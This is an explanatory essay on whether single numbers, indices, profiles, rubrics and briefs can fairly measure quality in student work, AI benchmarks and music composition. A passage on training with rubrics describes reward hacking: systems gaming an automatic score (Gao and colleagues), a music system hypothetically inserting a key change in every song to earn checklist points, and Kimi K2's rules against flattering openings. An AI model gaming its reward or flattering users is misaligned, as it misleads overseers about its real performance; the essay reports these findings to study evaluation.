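The corrections matter because employers and universities see only how the people they accept perform. Suppose school averages have a correlation of 0.50 with university results across all applicants, but the university admits a group whose averages vary half as much. Among the admitted students, the correlation falls to about 0.28, even though the averages are as informative about applicants as before. Roth and colleagues also corrected for unreliable measures of job performance. The corrected figure is the better guide to how well grades predict performance across all applicants,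 but an employer comparing people it has already hired will see a correlation closer to 0.16.

Brookhart and colleagues argue that teachers' grades reflect engagement and persistence as well as knowledge. If a music teacher gives credit for effort, her grades become harder to interpret as a measure of musical skill, such as the ability to write a fugue. But they may better predict whether a student will finish a degree, because persistence helps at university too.

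### What the average leaves out

Two students can have the same average and different profiles, as pieces A and B did. One might have 90 for composing and 50 for music history, and the other the reverse. A composition teacher would rather take the first, but couldn't identify that student from the averages. An average also hides changes over time, since a student who rose from 50 to 90 has the same average as one who fell from 90 to 50.

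Students also choose different subjects, and a given grade may be harder to get in one than in another. Ofqual's *Inter-subject comparability in GCSEs and A levels in summer 2024* compares how likely students are to achieve the same grade in different subjects. A student who picks a harshly graded subject can lower her average without being any less able.

Some American schools now report a separate grade for each skill or standard and keep effort out of the academic grades. Brookhart (2026), in *Changes in K-12 Grading Research Since 2016*, describes a survey of 96 music teachers in one state. The researchers judged that 40% of them actually used such a system. In another study, all seven teachers who graded by standards still had to convert the results into percentages and letter grades, because their schools' reporting systems required a single grade.

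### Experienced examiners, published rules and appeals

Defenders of marks can also point to who awards them and how. Ofqual says that examiners in England average 10 years' experience of examining and 20 of teaching. Exam boards publish their marking criteria, so candidates can find out beforehand what will earn marks. An employer who picks the candidate he likes best, by contrast, doesn't have to tell anyone his criteria.

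Candidates know less about how consistently examiners apply those criteria. Ofqual measures marking consistency every year but has said that publishing the annual figures might compromise the monitoring of live marking. The critic Dennis Sherwood complains that it has published the reliability of grades by subject just once, for 14 subjects, in 2018. Ofqual's worry is reasonable, since boards under pressure to improve their figures could choose test answers that are easier to mark. Still, a candidate with a history grade has good reason to want to know that the definitive grade might well be different.

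Appeals are better at correcting mistakes than at settling disagreements. A candidate just below a boundary has a strong reason to ask for a review, but one who is just above it because of generous marking has none, so most of the generous marks stand. Since 2016, reviewers in England have had to leave a mark unchanged if an examiner could reasonably have given it, even if they would have given a different one. This stops candidates from getting a second opinion just in the hope of a kinder examiner. It also means that if 69 and 71 are both reasonable marks for an essay and the boundary is 70, a candidate who got 69 can't get the higher grade on appeal.

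## Whether different abilities move together enough for one number

A single grade for a music course loses little information if candidates who compose well also tend to play, listen and analyse well. But two candidates with the same grade may share few skills if composing is largely unrelated to the other abilities. Since 1904, psychologists have measured how strongly human abilities correlate, and the makers of AI indices now rely on similar measurements. These come mostly from tests with right answers, so they are stronger evidence for using a single number to summarise that kind of work than for using one that also covers writing songs.

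### How much the first component carries

Suppose a school gives k tests, rescales each to a variance of 1, and finds the same positive correlation r between every pair. The first principal component, the composite that varies most between pupils, weights all the tests equally here, at 1/√k each so that the squares add up to 1. Its variance is

(1/k) × (k + k(k − 1)r) = 1 + (k − 1)r.

The tests have a total variance of k, and the component's share of it is therefore

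(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

| Correlation between tests | Share with 4 tests | Share with 10 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 28% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 91% |

If four tests all correlate with one another at 0.6, a single number can capture 70% of their variance, and each test correlates with that number at 0.84. If the tests correlate at only 0.2, the share is 40%, but it would be 25% even if they were unrelated. Adding more tests that correlate equally strongly doesn't help, because the share falls towards the correlation between tests.

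If craft and originality are negatively correlated, the component measures the difference between them instead of their sum. At a correlation of −0.5, the difference carries 75% of the variance and the sum carries 25%. The most informative single number would then show whether a composer leans towards craft or originality, but not who is better.

### The general factor and Thomson's alternative

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolboys' standing in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and their ability to tell pitches apart. All 15 correlations between these six measures were positive. Music correlated at 0.63 with classics and 0.51 with mathematics, and the average correlation was about 0.61. If every correlation equalled that average, one number would account for about 68% of the variance in the six measures.

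Spearman proposed that every test draws on one general ability, which he called g, and on another ability specific to that test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their correlations with g. For example, tests that correlate with g at 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate with each other at 0.56. Later researchers found positive correlations in almost every set of mental tests, and a general factor usually accounts for about 40% to 50% of the variance.

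The factor doesn't show that a general ability exists. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson used artificial scores to show that many independent abilities can produce the same pattern. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Two tests then share 36 on average, so they correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. With twenty such tests, the first component accounts for 62% of the variance, although it is very unlikely that any of the 100 abilities affects every test.

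Correlations alone can't show which account is right, but the two imply different effects of training. On Spearman's account, anything that raised g would improve every result, whereas on Thomson's, a pupil who improves her memory for melodies does better only on the tests that use it.

Both accounts describe differences between people, and neither implies that any one person is equally good at everything. If four tests correlate at 0.6 and the scores are normally distributed, the gap between a pupil's best and worst results averages 1.3 standard deviations, or about 20 marks if the standard deviation is 15. Correlations are also unaffected by differences in average marks between skills. If every composer in a competition scored exactly three marks lower for harmony than for melody, the two sets of marks would still correlate perfectly.

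### One capability number for 179 models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each AI model one capability number and each benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) one difficulty on the same scale. They assume that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps the score between 0 and 1. The slope α is large when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The formula is close to the one that separated song quality from voters' severity in the AI Song Contest.

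The researchers set the scale's starting point and unit by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which gives predicted WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The same two models would score 3% and 65% on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, so easy tests show little of the difference between strong models.

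The data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible scores are missing. Two models with no benchmark in common can still get comparable capability numbers if other models were tested on the benchmarks of both. An algorithm adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

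One number does well by this standard. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions explain 81% of the variance on average. The exceptions follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 beats its prediction on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models fall short on a benchmark that involves images, where Google's Gemini models do better than predicted. Ho and colleagues also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of essentially the same data, in which two components explain most of the variance. The first is roughly their capability number, and Burnham called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Ho and colleagues agree that capability isn't really one-dimensional and say they chose one dimension for simplicity.

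The fit is probably also better because the models vary widely. Correlations weaken in a narrower group, such as students a university has already admitted. If four benchmarks correlate at 0.9 across several years of models but at only 0.5 among models from the same few months, the first component's share of the variance drops from 93% to 63%. So a single number can track progress over years very well and still be a poor way to choose between current leading models. Ho and colleagues found that their top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another, when the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year.

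The research organisation Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Non-reasoning models have gained 6 points a year. Small gaps between scores mean little here too. Gemini 2.5 Pro has 144.6 and OpenAI's o3 has 147.1, but their 90% intervals overlap, and the gap equals about two months of progress in the top score.

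The capability number also depends on which benchmarks exist. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, as with near-duplicate criteria in a composite. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A collection with twenty songwriting benchmarks might produce a different first component.

### GPT-6 Astra on three versions of an index

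An index can also average test results without assuming that they share a common factor. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index in which knowledge work, coding, science and general tests each count for a quarter. The company often revises the list of tests, and GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, shows how much the revisions matter.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model a score of 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the index. Days later, Artificial Analysis gave it 53 on version 4.3. Here are the five models that both pages list.

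| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | −12.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 | −12.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 | −12.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | −8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | −13.9 |

The first column comes from a company with a product to sell, but its figure for Opus 5 matches the 63 that Artificial Analysis (2026) had announced in August. A harder set of tests explains why every score fell, but not why Astra rose from fourth of the five to a tie for first, or why its lead over OpenAI's previous model, Sol, grew from 0.3 points to 6.

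Two revisions came between these figures. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which all six models in OpenAI's table score between 92.6% and 96.0%. Scores that close raise every total by about the same amount and hardly affect the order. Artificial Analysis replaced it with a test of long business projects and another of reading professional documents. Version 4.3 added harder computing tasks and a new test of office workflows. Artificial Analysis wanted more realistic work, and more tests with private questions that developers can't train on. These are good reasons, but someone with equally good reasons could have chosen other tests and ranked the models differently.

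Most of Astra's 6-point lead over Sol on version 4.3 comes from two of the eleven components. Artificial Analysis reports that Astra's hallucination rate (how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't know the right one) was 51%, compared with Sol's 92%. At a weight of 5%, that difference accounts for 2.1 points of the lead. Astra also scored 19 points higher on the computing tasks, which have a weight of 10%, adding another 1.9. Someone who needs neither strength has much less reason to prefer Astra. Fable 5.1 has the same total as Astra but does better on the long business projects and on scientific programming.

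The index has changed again since then, and Artificial Analysis' later page *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model 57. The rise from 53 isn't evidence that the model improved, because the tests are different. As we saw with composites, the choice of weights hardly matters when many criteria correlate strongly. These revisions reordered the leaders, which suggests that the tests correlate too weakly among current models for the choice to be harmless.

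### Eighteen scales and ten faculties

Supporters of profiles object that an average doesn't show which tasks a system will fail. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that averages 79.8% on a mathematics competition. The average doesn't show how the model's chance of success differs between an easy question and a very hard one.

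Their alternative, ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels), describes questions and systems on the same 18 scales. Eleven scales cover broad abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. Each scale has a rubric that describes demand levels from 0 to 5 and above. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The researchers plot a system's success against the demand on each scale, then use the 18 curves to estimate 18 abilities.

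In their example, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The system should fail, because its second ability is 2 and the question requires 4. Comparing averages would instead predict success, because the average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25.

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models. Their method predicted success on new questions better than programs that learned directly from the questions' text, especially on unfamiliar tasks. They also found that different changes improve different abilities. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while reasoning in steps raised scores for logic, quantitative reasoning and social understanding. These findings fit Thomson's account better than the idea that a single ability raises all scores together, although the models are now old and the pattern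 may have changed.

Google DeepMind has proposed a profile based on human psychology. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (artificial general intelligence), by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), divides general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Its co-authors include Shane Legg, who co-invented the Legg–Hutter score and now also supports reporting ten results. AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks, and a system's result on each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms.

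One example profile shows a system above the human median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would have such a profile. If each pair correlated at 0.5, with normally distributed scores, one in 11 would. So even with a strong general factor, most people would be below the median on at least one faculty.

The profiles in the paper are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues think existing benchmarks leave large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Each of the ten results in a profile would also combine several tasks, so someone would have to choose the tasks and a rule for combining them for each result.

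### Stating a theory of capability

Whoever makes a profile must decide which abilities each question tests, and this decision can change the results. In *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, Nathanael Jo and Ashia Wilson argue that anyone who reports a capability should first say what they mean by capability. They compare several theories. A plain average treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory, the basis of Ho and colleagues' approach, estimates a hidden ability and allows for the difficulty of each question. Other models assume a list of separate skills and a map from questions to the skills they require.

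Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the same answers from seven small open models on eight tasks, with each question worded in several ways. Average scores and item response theory mostly ranked the models the same way. But one model had the same accuracy on two tasks and got a higher ability estimate on the task with harder questions.

Estimates differed more between the two theories with separate skills. In both, recommending films requires social reasoning. In the simpler theory, the only explanation for bad recommendations was weak social reasoning. The other also included knowledge of the world, so some failures could be due to missing knowledge, and its estimates of social reasoning were much higher, even though the models' answers were the same. The same problem would arise in testing a system that composes music. If it writes poor chorales, it may be bad at harmony or may know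 little Bach, and its score for harmony depends on whether the evaluator's theory allows for both.

Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to publish a card that states what a higher score means, what structure the tasks have, which sources of variation they modelled or held fixed, and whether other plausible theories give similar results. They accept that benchmarks can be used simply as engineering tools, since everyone can calculate an average quickly, but point out that an average still involves assumptions about what counts as noise. That seems right, and it matters most when someone reuses the number for a broader claim. A developer choosing between two versions of a program may need only the average, but a company that advertises one of them as more creative needs a theory of creativity to support the claim.

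### How much of an index is open-ended

Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, from November 2026, has nine tests. We can group their weights by how the company scores each test.

| Method of scoring | Weight |
|---|---|
| Comparing answers with known ones | 35% |
| Running a program that checks the result | 30% |
| Applying written criteria, sometimes along with such a program | 20% |
| Applying written criteria and choosing the better of two submissions | 15% |

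The last row is AA-Briefcase, the test of long business projects. An AI judge drawn from a panel of three checks the submitted files against yes-or-no criteria. Judges from a second panel compare pairs of submissions, once for the quality of their analysis and once for the quality of their presentation. If the criteria and the two comparisons counted equally, judgements of quality without an answer key would make up about 10% of the index. In version 4.3, tests that included such comparisons made up 25% of the index, but Artificial Analysis has since removed one of them.

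None of the nine tests requires a system to produce a song, a story or a picture. The company does compare systems on product and brand videos that they design in code, with an AI model choosing the better of two, but it reports those results separately. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra includes a test of turning printed string quartets into digital notation, with scores of 0.84 for Astra and 0.19 for Sol. Every note in that test has a correct answer, so a system could do it perfectly without being able to compose even a short passage of good music.

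Burnell and colleagues leave creativity out of their ten faculties. They say the quality of a creative result is hard to evaluate because it is highly subjective and depends on the field. They would instead test related processes, such as coming up with many different ideas. Their percentages would also be less informative for composing than for memory, because most adults have never written a piece for string quartet. A system could outperform 99% of the sample and still be worse than an ordinary composition student.

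The little evidence on whether the general factor extends to creative work is mixed. In the BlenderWorld test of 3D scenes, ranking 13 systems by visual quality gave almost the same order as ranking them by the requirements they met. That suggests a common factor, at least for work that also demands a lot of technical skill. But the image generators in Hopkins and colleagues' study followed instructions equally well but differed by almost a point in visual appeal. Astra was also better than Sol at analysing business projects but worse at presenting them, and Artificial Analysis still ranked Sol first for presentation. Presentation isn't art, but it is one of the few things in the index that a judge assesses by preference, and its score fell while the total rose.

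A direct test would run the same systems on an existing index and a large set of song briefs, have listeners rate the songs, and correlate the systems' index scores with their average song ratings. Noise in the ratings would lower the observed correlation. If the true correlation were 0.6 and the listeners' averages had a reliability of 0.50, the expected observed correlation would be only about 0.42, even with a perfectly reliable index. The test would also need many systems. With 13, as in BlenderWorld, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.87, which is consistent with a general factor that covers songwriting well or one that is almost unrelated to it.

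## Whether a detailed brief or rubric makes observers agree

If listeners disagree about a song partly because they want different things from it, telling them what the client wants should bring their marks closer together. Researchers have tested versions of this idea with teachers, doctors and AI systems. A good brief or rubric often helps observers agree on whether a piece of work fits it, but there is much less evidence that it helps them agree on whether the work is good. Few studies measure these two kinds of agreement separately.

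### Meeting the brief and being good

Experts might include on a checklist for compositions the question of whether the melody contains a note outside the expected scale (Rossignol, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026, *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity*). Two examiners who expect the same scale will nearly always give the same answer, but they can still disagree about whether the note improves the melody or is a mistake.

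A total score can hide this. Suppose two examiners always agree on a set of yes-or-no questions, but their opinions of how good the pieces are have nothing in common. If both parts vary equally from piece to piece and are unrelated, and the yes-or-no questions have a weight of w, the examiners' totals have a correlation of

w² / (w² + (1 − w)²).

The correlation is 0.50 when the yes-or-no questions carry half the weight. Raising their weight to 80% increases the correlation to 0.94, although the examiners agree no more than before about which pieces are good.

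It therefore helps to see agreement for each criterion. In the data that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed, trained raters used a written rubric to score news summaries from 1 to 7. For 371 summaries with at least two raters, agreement was highest on factual accuracy, with a weighted kappa of 0.50, and lowest on coherence, at 0.31. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Both figures are modest, partly because raters gave so many 7s, which lowers kappa. Raters agreed almost as much on overall quality (0.47) as on factual accuracy.

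### Rubrics, examples and training

In 2007 the education researchers Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics. They concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they list separate criteria, are written for the task, and come with examples of marked work or training for the markers. They also concluded that a rubric alone doesn't make judgements more valid. *A review of rubric use in higher education* similarly reports that rubrics tend to lead markers to interpret students' work in fairly similar ways, and recommends more attention to validity.

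An experiment at California State University, Long Beach, shows what can happen without that support. Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, asked education and business students to mark an essay on globalisation out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one. Most of the education students were already working as teachers. Some markers got an elegant essay that didn't properly answer the question. The others got one that answered it fully, but the researchers had added 20 errors in spelling, grammar and structure.

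| Essay | Markers | Average without rubric | Average with rubric | Standard deviation without | Standard deviation with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elegant, incomplete answer | Education | 79.6 | 68.0 | 10.5 | 15.1 |
| Elegant, incomplete answer | Business | 67.8 | 58.4 | 10.2 | 14.3 |
| Full answer, many errors | Education | 72.8 | 58.5 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Full answer, many errors | Business | 73.1 | 59.2 | 12.6 | 14.9 |

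Rezaei and Lovorn expected the rubric to bring the marks closer together, but the marks became more spread out in all four groups. Validity didn't improve either. Writing mechanics counted for only 10 of the 100 points, yet the education students still scored the elegant essay much higher. That essay didn't address the question, but markers gave it 18 out of 25 for doing so, compared with 16 for the essay that did. They also gave it an average of 8.7 out of 15 for citations, although it cited no sources. At least one marker seems to have given it 22 out of 15, though this may be a typing error.

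The category scores suggest that the totals varied so much because markers who were generous in one category tended to be generous in all of them, from either general leniency or a halo effect. If markers' scores for the elegant essay in the five categories had been uncorrelated, their totals would have had a standard deviation of about 10. The actual figure was 16, which implies an average correlation of about 0.4 between categories.

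Everyone in the experiment used the rubric second, so some of the change may come from rereading the essay. Each marker saw only one essay, so the results can't show whether a rubric helps people rank several essays correctly. Rezaei and Lovorn also chose essays in which style and content pointed in opposite directions, which is unusual. The markers had no training in using this rubric, and Rezaei and Lovorn recommend rubrics written for a specific task, with examples. So the result fits Jonsson and Svingby's review reasonably well.

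The layout of a rubric can also encourage markers to score every criterion from one overall impression. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) found this with a grid rubric for school writing. If every criterion has the same number of levels, a marker who has decided that a pupil is "about a 3" can easily give a 3 on each one. Giving each criterion as many levels as markers can distinguish makes this harder.

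Markers' experience may matter more than the type of rubric they use. Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026), in *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, had markers grade undergraduate essays with both an overall scale and a set of separate criteria. They concluded that the markers' experience determined reliability. In Sweden, where grades decide who gets into upper-secondary schools and universities, Jönsson, Balan and Hartell (2021) reported in *Analytic or holistic?* that official measures to make teachers' grading more consistent had not worked.

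Critics also worry that a rubric stops original work from getting the credit it deserves. If a pupil breaks a rule deliberately and to good effect, a marker who follows the rubric has to take off a point. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics* reports this concern, along with the education researcher Royce Sadler's argument that rubrics can distort grading decisions. It then cites Panadero and Jonsson (2020), who reply in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* that most of the major criticisms lack evidence and rely too heavily on anecdotes. Their complaint is fair, but it leaves open whether rubrics penalise originality. Someone could test this by having experienced composers pick the most original pieces in a set and checking whether other markers rank those pieces lower when they use a rubric.

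### Stating the context first

In some studies, people comparing two answers from an AI system agree with one another only about 65% of the time. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, think this is partly because the question leaves too much out. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking. They propose choosing a context first and then asking which answer is better in that context. They credit the idea of describing the important context in words to earlier researchers, who suggested it after struggling to label answers consistently themselves.

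They also prove that a system's error in estimating how much better one answer is than another can't exceed the sum of two parts:

error ≤ error in judging under the true context + effect of assuming the wrong context.

In the running example, piece A leads B by 0.75 for listener 1 and trails it by 1.25 for listener 2. Suppose a system is writing for listener 1 but isn't told so, and it assumes the client is listener 2, whose preferences it estimates exactly. It then puts A 1.25 behind when A is really 0.75 ahead, an error of 2. If told the client was listener 1, it would have estimated A's lead at 0.5, so only 0.25 of the error comes from misjudging listener 1's taste. The other 1.75 comes from assuming the wrong listener, which one sentence in the brief would have prevented.

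To test whether systems can use such a sentence, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which each pair of answers comes with two contexts that reverse the preference. Nobody can do better than guess without seeing the context. In one example, a user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer stresses nutrition and history, and the other the benefits to the pizza industry. The context is either a short criterion, such as "considers the economic impact", or a description of the user's situation.

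| Judge | Correct without context | Correct with criterion | Correct with situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 52% | 93% | 81% |
| Model trained on similar examples | 51% | 99% | 96% |
| People, 100 examples | not measured | 97% | 95% |

A large gain is to be expected here, because the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write these examples so that the right choice would be easy to see once the context was known. The human figures also can't be compared with the earlier 65%, which came from different questions. They show that people can tell which essay discusses economics, but people who agree on that may still disagree about whether the essay is any good.

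Adding context improved agreement with real users' preferences much less. Pitis and colleagues took 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two AI answers, and had GPT-4 guess a context for each. With these guesses, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the users rose from 72% to 77%, and the specially trained model's rose from 77% to 78%. Agreement rose to 86% and 91% when GPT-4 wrote the context after seeing which answer the user had chosen, but a context written that way can reveal the choice.

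Automated judges also don't always follow the brief. In another test, the instructions asked for bad answers and told the judge to rate them higher. GPT-4 Turbo had agreed with users' choices 72% of the time. Reversing all its preferences would have lowered that to 28%, but it fell only to 39%. Agreement for a reward model called UltraRM fell only from 77% to 72%, so the instructions had almost no effect on it.

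A context can describe a person instead of a task. The researchers invented five users, and GPT-4 Turbo chose between answers as each user would. The specially trained model matched 53% of these choices with no information about the user and 80% with the user's profile. With a profile that GPT-4 Turbo had inferred from the user's earlier choices, it matched 64% after two choices and 76% after 32. But a language model simulated the five users, and real users are less consistent. When GPT-4 Turbo scored the answers one at a time from the full profiles, it matched only 74% of its own earlier choices.

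### Doctors with yes-or-no criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics to grade answers in conversations about health. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar benchmark, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. A typical conversation has 11 criteria, and an AI model, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each one. OpenAI also had doctors make some of these decisions, so HealthBench also shows how well people agree on a single yes-or-no question about a single answer.

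In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no decisions by 186 doctors, who used 34 criteria that a group of doctors had agreed on. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They said yes 77% of the time, and if they had done so at random, two of them would have disagreed in about 35% of cases, which gives a kappa of a little under 0.4. Without a comparison group that had no criteria, we can't tell how much the rubric helped, but the results show that a lot of disagreement can remain after experts have broken a judgement into small questions.

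Very little of that disagreement came from differences in how strict the doctors were, which accounted for 2.4% of the variance in their decisions. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variance in whether doctors said yes, but only about 4% to 7% of the variance in whether they disagreed, so rewriting the worst criteria would probably do little to reduce disagreement. Criteria that called for a value judgement produced slightly more disagreement than factual ones. Most of the variation depended on the particular answer, and doctors disagreed most about borderline answers.

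A fuller description of the case might help more than a better rubric. A separate panel of doctors had labelled some conversations as missing context or ambiguously worded. The odds that doctors disagreed were 2.55 times as high in these conversations as in those with no uncertainty. If doctors would otherwise have disagreed on 20% of decisions, they would disagree on about 39% in these conversations. Doctors did not disagree more where medicine has no settled answer, possibly because they can agree that a good reply should admit the uncertainty. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variance in disagreement, and nobody has yet supplied the missing details and asked the doctors again.

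*GAPS* (2025), another medical benchmark, objects instead that HealthBench's rubrics don't explain why one point counts for more than another, so doctors could agree that an answer meets a criterion that medical evidence doesn't support. GAPS generates its criteria from published clinical guidelines. This makes sense for medicine, where a guideline can rest on trials of what helps patients. A music jury has no such trials, so it would still have to decide for itself how many points a good modulation is worth.

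### Criteria that change during marking

People may also change their criteria as they apply them. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched nine people who build software with language models grade the models' output and write grading criteria. The participants needed criteria to grade with, but changed their minds about the criteria as they graded. Some of the new criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs the participants had seen, so they couldn't have written them beforehand. The researchers called this criteria drift.

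Nine people are too few to show how common drift is, but anyone who has marked essays will probably recognise it. An examiner who decides after 40 compositions that unusual rhythms deserve credit has treated the first 40 candidates unfairly unless she re-marks their work. If two examiners each revise their criteria as they go, they may agree less than when they started. English exam boards partly deal with this by having senior examiners try out a draft mark scheme on real scripts and amend it before the main marking begins. That works for an exam whose scripts all arrive at once, but a system that keeps composing will eventually write something the rubric's drafters didn't foresee.

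### Training a system to score well

Developers also use rubrics as training targets. Experts write criteria, a language model checks a system's output against them, and a program combines the results into a single reward. Rossignol and colleagues note that this allows reinforcement learning on tasks without a single checkable answer, and that companies such as Scale AI and Mercor now sell expert-written rubrics.

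In 2025 Anisha Gunjal and colleagues reported that a model trained on rubrics written for each question did better on part of HealthBench than one trained on a single overall rating, by more than a quarter in the best case. Because HealthBench also uses rubrics, the result shows that such training teaches a model to satisfy criteria of this kind, including ones it hasn't seen, but not that patients would find the answers more useful.

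Rossignol and colleagues doubt that the approach would work for music. Expert rubrics are expensive, and somebody has to revise them as systems and aims change. It is also unclear how to check each criterion, which could be done by a model that listens to the recording or by a separate formula for each question. Their most serious objection is that a higher total might mean that the music fits the checklist better, not that it is more creative. If a checklist gives a point for a change of key, a system could learn to put one in every song, and all the examiners would agree that each song deserved the point.

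There is good evidence that training a model against an automatic score can eventually worsen the performance that the score is meant to measure. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models against an imitation of a reward model, so they could track both the imitation's score and the original's. The imitation score kept rising, but the original score rose at first and then fell. A rubric is easier to inspect than a learned score, and its writers can amend it when they see a system exploiting it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this for Kimi K2, which it trained partly on rubrics for tasks such as creative writing. It added rules against opening with a compliment to the user and against explaining why an answer is good. It acknowledged that its rules might also favour confident answers, even to ambiguous questions.

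The best evidence for music comes from MusicRL, a 2024 Google system that turns text into music. The researchers trained one version on automatic scores for sound quality and for how well the music matched the text, and another on 300,000 choices users made between pairs of clips. Listeners preferred both versions to the original system, but they liked a version trained on both the scores and the users' choices most. The researchers concluded that matching the text and sounding good account for only part of what people prefer. So even a system that follows its brief better can still learn things from listeners that the brief didn't contain.

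### Value, novelty and surprise

Rossignol and colleagues propose measuring musical creativity with formulas instead of a checklist. They follow the philosopher Margaret Boden, who describes a creative idea as valuable, novel and surprising, and they would measure each quality separately.

*Surprise* depends on how likely a listener was to expect what comes next. If an event has probability P given what came before, its surprise is

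−log P.

In their example, a chord sequence in C major leads the listener to expect a final C major chord, and the composer writes A minor instead. Suppose that in the music this listener knows, C major follows 80% of the time and A minor 5%. Using logarithms to base 2, the expected ending scores 0.3 bits and the unexpected one 4.3. One can average this over a whole piece, and do the same for rhythm. (Boden also describes the surprise of seeing that something odd fits after all, and that of an idea that had seemed impossible. Rossignol and colleagues don't think anyone can measure these directly yet.)

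*Novelty* is a piece's distance from the music a system learned from. A program turns each recording into a list of numbers and measures distance as the angle between two lists. The researchers suggest using either the average distance or the distance to the nearest training piece. A system that copies one song out of 10,000 could have a large average distance, since the song may be unlike most of the others, but its nearest distance would be zero.

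*Value* is the hardest of the three. One proposal is to estimate how pleasant (v) and how arousing (a) the music is at each moment, with zero as neutral, and average the distance from neutral, √(v² + a²). A harsh alarm with v = −0.8 and a = 0.6 scores 1.0, while a gentle lullaby with v = 0.6 and a = −0.3 scores 0.67. The formula measures how strong a feeling is, regardless of whether anyone would want it. The estimates are also rough, since an earlier attempt to predict listeners' ratings explained 58% of the variance for arousal but only 28% for pleasantness.

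Rossignol and colleagues decline to add the three qualities together. They note that novelty and surprise often occur together, and that people tend to enjoy a balance of the familiar and the unexpected. Learning the weights from listeners' ratings would also bring back the subjectivity they hoped to reduce. However, they suggest using some of the measurements as training targets, and measurements used that way are open to their own objection to checklists. For example, one of their measures of surprise is the variety of notes in a melody, and a melody of notes picked at random from the twelve pitches would score close to the maximum.

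Rossignol and colleagues have not yet compared the measurements with human judgements. In an earlier study, 43 listeners hardly distinguished novelty from surprise when they rated unfinished pieces, which is some reason for caution. Rossignol and colleagues answer that a computer could separate the two in finished music, since a piece can be unlike anything in a collection and still be predictable from one bar to the next. That is plausible, but a distinction that listeners don't notice may not help to predict what they think of a song.

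The formulas also still depend on an assumed listener. To calculate what she expects, the researchers assume that she knows the music released from 50 years before her birth until today, plus the classics of her region. For someone born in 2000, that means everything since 1950. This assumption works like a brief, and anyone with the same data and software could repeat the calculation exactly. But if listeners 1 and 2 were born in the same year and grew up in the same town, every piece would get the same score for both of them, and they would still disagree about A and B.
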